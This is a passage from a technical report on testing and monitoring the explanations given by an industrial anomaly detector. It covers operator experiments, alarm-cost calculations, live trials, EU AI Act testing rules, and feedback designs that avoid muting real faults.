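In the next test, staff review false alarms from the shadow run and faults with confirmed causes, away from the live screens. For some of the real faults, the explanation should point to the wrong equipment, because misplaced highlights caused many of the mistakes in the chocolate-mould experiments. Each person sees half the cases with explanations and half without, in random order, and nobody sees the same case twice. Both versions should include the trend charts that staff normally use, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra data rather than the explanation.

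Suppose 12 operators each judge 20 real and 20 false alarms, half of each with explanations. That gives 120 judgments of false alarms with explanations and 120 without. If explanations raised the share of false alarms that operators reject from 70% to 85%, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The actual chance is somewhat lower, because judgments by the same person or about the same case tend to be alike. A plant with only five operators can still find serious confusion, but it is unlikely to get a reliable percentage.

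The results need adjusting before anyone adds up the benefits. Half the alarms in this test are real, compared with 8.7% in the earlier example. At that precision, with inspections at €2,000 and missed failures at €50,000, the change in cost per 100 alarms is

$$\Delta C = 4{,}176\,a-1{,}826\,b$$

Here $a$ is the increase in the share of real alarms that staff dismiss, and $b$ is the increase in the share of false alarms that they reject, both in percentage points. Each extra point of real alarms dismissed therefore cancels the savings from rejecting about 2.3 more points of false alarms.

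If explanations lead staff to reject 60% of false alarms instead of 30%, but also to dismiss 10% of real ones instead of 5%, the plant saves about €339 per alarm. If staff dismiss 20% of real alarms instead, the plant loses about €79 per alarm. Staff reject twice as many false alarms in both cases, so readers of a report that gave only that figure could not tell the saving from the loss. For faults that could injure people, the plant should not accept more missed alarms in exchange for lower inspection costs.

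Opinions are also worth collecting, but they cannot replace scored decisions. The EXPLAIN Project recommends combining surveys and interviews with realistic tasks, where researchers can time people and see where they hesitate. It also found that operators tend to turn the discussion to the process, so whoever runs the session may have to bring them back to the model's output. Staff will know they are being tested and that some alarms are wrong, so they may be more careful than on a night shift.

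### A limited live trial

The detector can now go live on a few machines, with all existing alarms and automatic trips still working. For every alarm, the plant records who saw it, what they did, how long they took and what the inspection found. This adds the repair to the outputs and user responses that the workflow records. The trial should stop if the alarms distract staff from other urgent work, or if anyone disables another protection because the detector seems to make it unnecessary.

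Dismissed alarms need to be inspected too, because inspecting only accepted alarms can make a misleading explanation look successful. In the earlier cost example, about 0.9% of the alarms that staff dismissed with a good explanation were real, compared with 5.4% for a misleading one. Suppose the plant inspects 60 dismissed alarms at random and fails the explanation if two or more were real. The misleading explanation would have about an 84% chance of failing, and the good one about a 10% chance.

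One machine in that example would take more than nine months to produce 60 dismissed alarms, while ten machines would take about a month. The 60 inspections would cost €120,000 at €2,000 each, so a plant might use cheaper field checks where they can reveal the fault. Waiting for a planned stop costs less still, but the fault may get worse in the meantime.

A provider may need more than the plant's permission to test a high-risk detector there before release. The European Union now allows such tests outside its supervised test programmes for AI in most regulated products, but they must follow the AI Act's rules and a real-world testing plan. For machinery, each member state decides whether to allow the tests and sets the detailed rules.

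### Rechecking explanations after retraining

Retraining can change the explanations even when accuracy stays the same, so engineers should keep the 20 cases from the first review and run every new version on them. If the top three signals change in any case, an engineer reviews that case again. The new version can then run in shadow mode beside the old one for a few weeks, which shows where their alarms differ while the old detector still protects the machines.

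Faubel and colleagues include some of the necessary records. Their system must track which explanation method belongs to each model and keep the explanations it generates for later review. But experts review the explanations only during development, not when the model is later updated. The system can also retrain a model automatically when its performance falls below a threshold, and then deploy the new version. A person should approve each new version before it is deployed, because it could rely on a new shortcut that nobody has checked for.

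They also propose monitoring four properties of explanations:

- completeness, or how much of the output the listed signals account for
- stability, or how much small changes in the readings matter
- fidelity, or how closely the explanation matches the model
- relevance, or how well it leaves out unimportant information

An explanation could score well on all four and still direct a technician to a healthy sensor. A plant should also track how often the repair crew found the fault where the explanation pointed. If that rate falls after an update, engineers can return to the previous version while they investigate.

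The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance after sale. The Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. Plants whose detectors are not high-risk could use the same template.

### Feedback that does not silence real alarms

Boxberg's operators worried, with reason, that colleagues who reject every anomaly would teach the detector to ignore real faults. If staff reject 100 alarms without checking and 8.7% of alarms are real, nearly nine faults enter the training data labelled as normal operation.

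The EXPLAIN Project lists a method called "Spamfilter", and one of its aims for feedback is to stop similar anomalies from coming back. Muting a pattern is useful when a harmless event recurs every Monday. But a drifting thermometer and a hot bearing can produce nearly the same pattern, so muting one may mute the other. Even a rule that mutes a pattern only after three rejections is risky, because at 8.7% precision there is about a 24% chance that at least one of the three alarms was real.

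Excluding data can cause similar harm. The workflow from Faubel and colleagues should let users mark samples as "bad", which keeps other parts of the system from using them. That helps with a broken sensor, but if someone marks a real fault as bad data, the fault disappears from both training and future tests.

The EXPLAIN Project suggests combining feedback from several people, attaching confidence scores to it and having experts review it. These measures reduce careless mistakes, but several operators can share the same wrong belief about a machine, so only the repair crew's findings should change the training data. An operator could still mute an alarm, but it would stay in the log and come back after a fixed time, such as one week. Before releasing a retrained detector, engineers would check that it still raises an alarm for every confirmed fault the old one caught.
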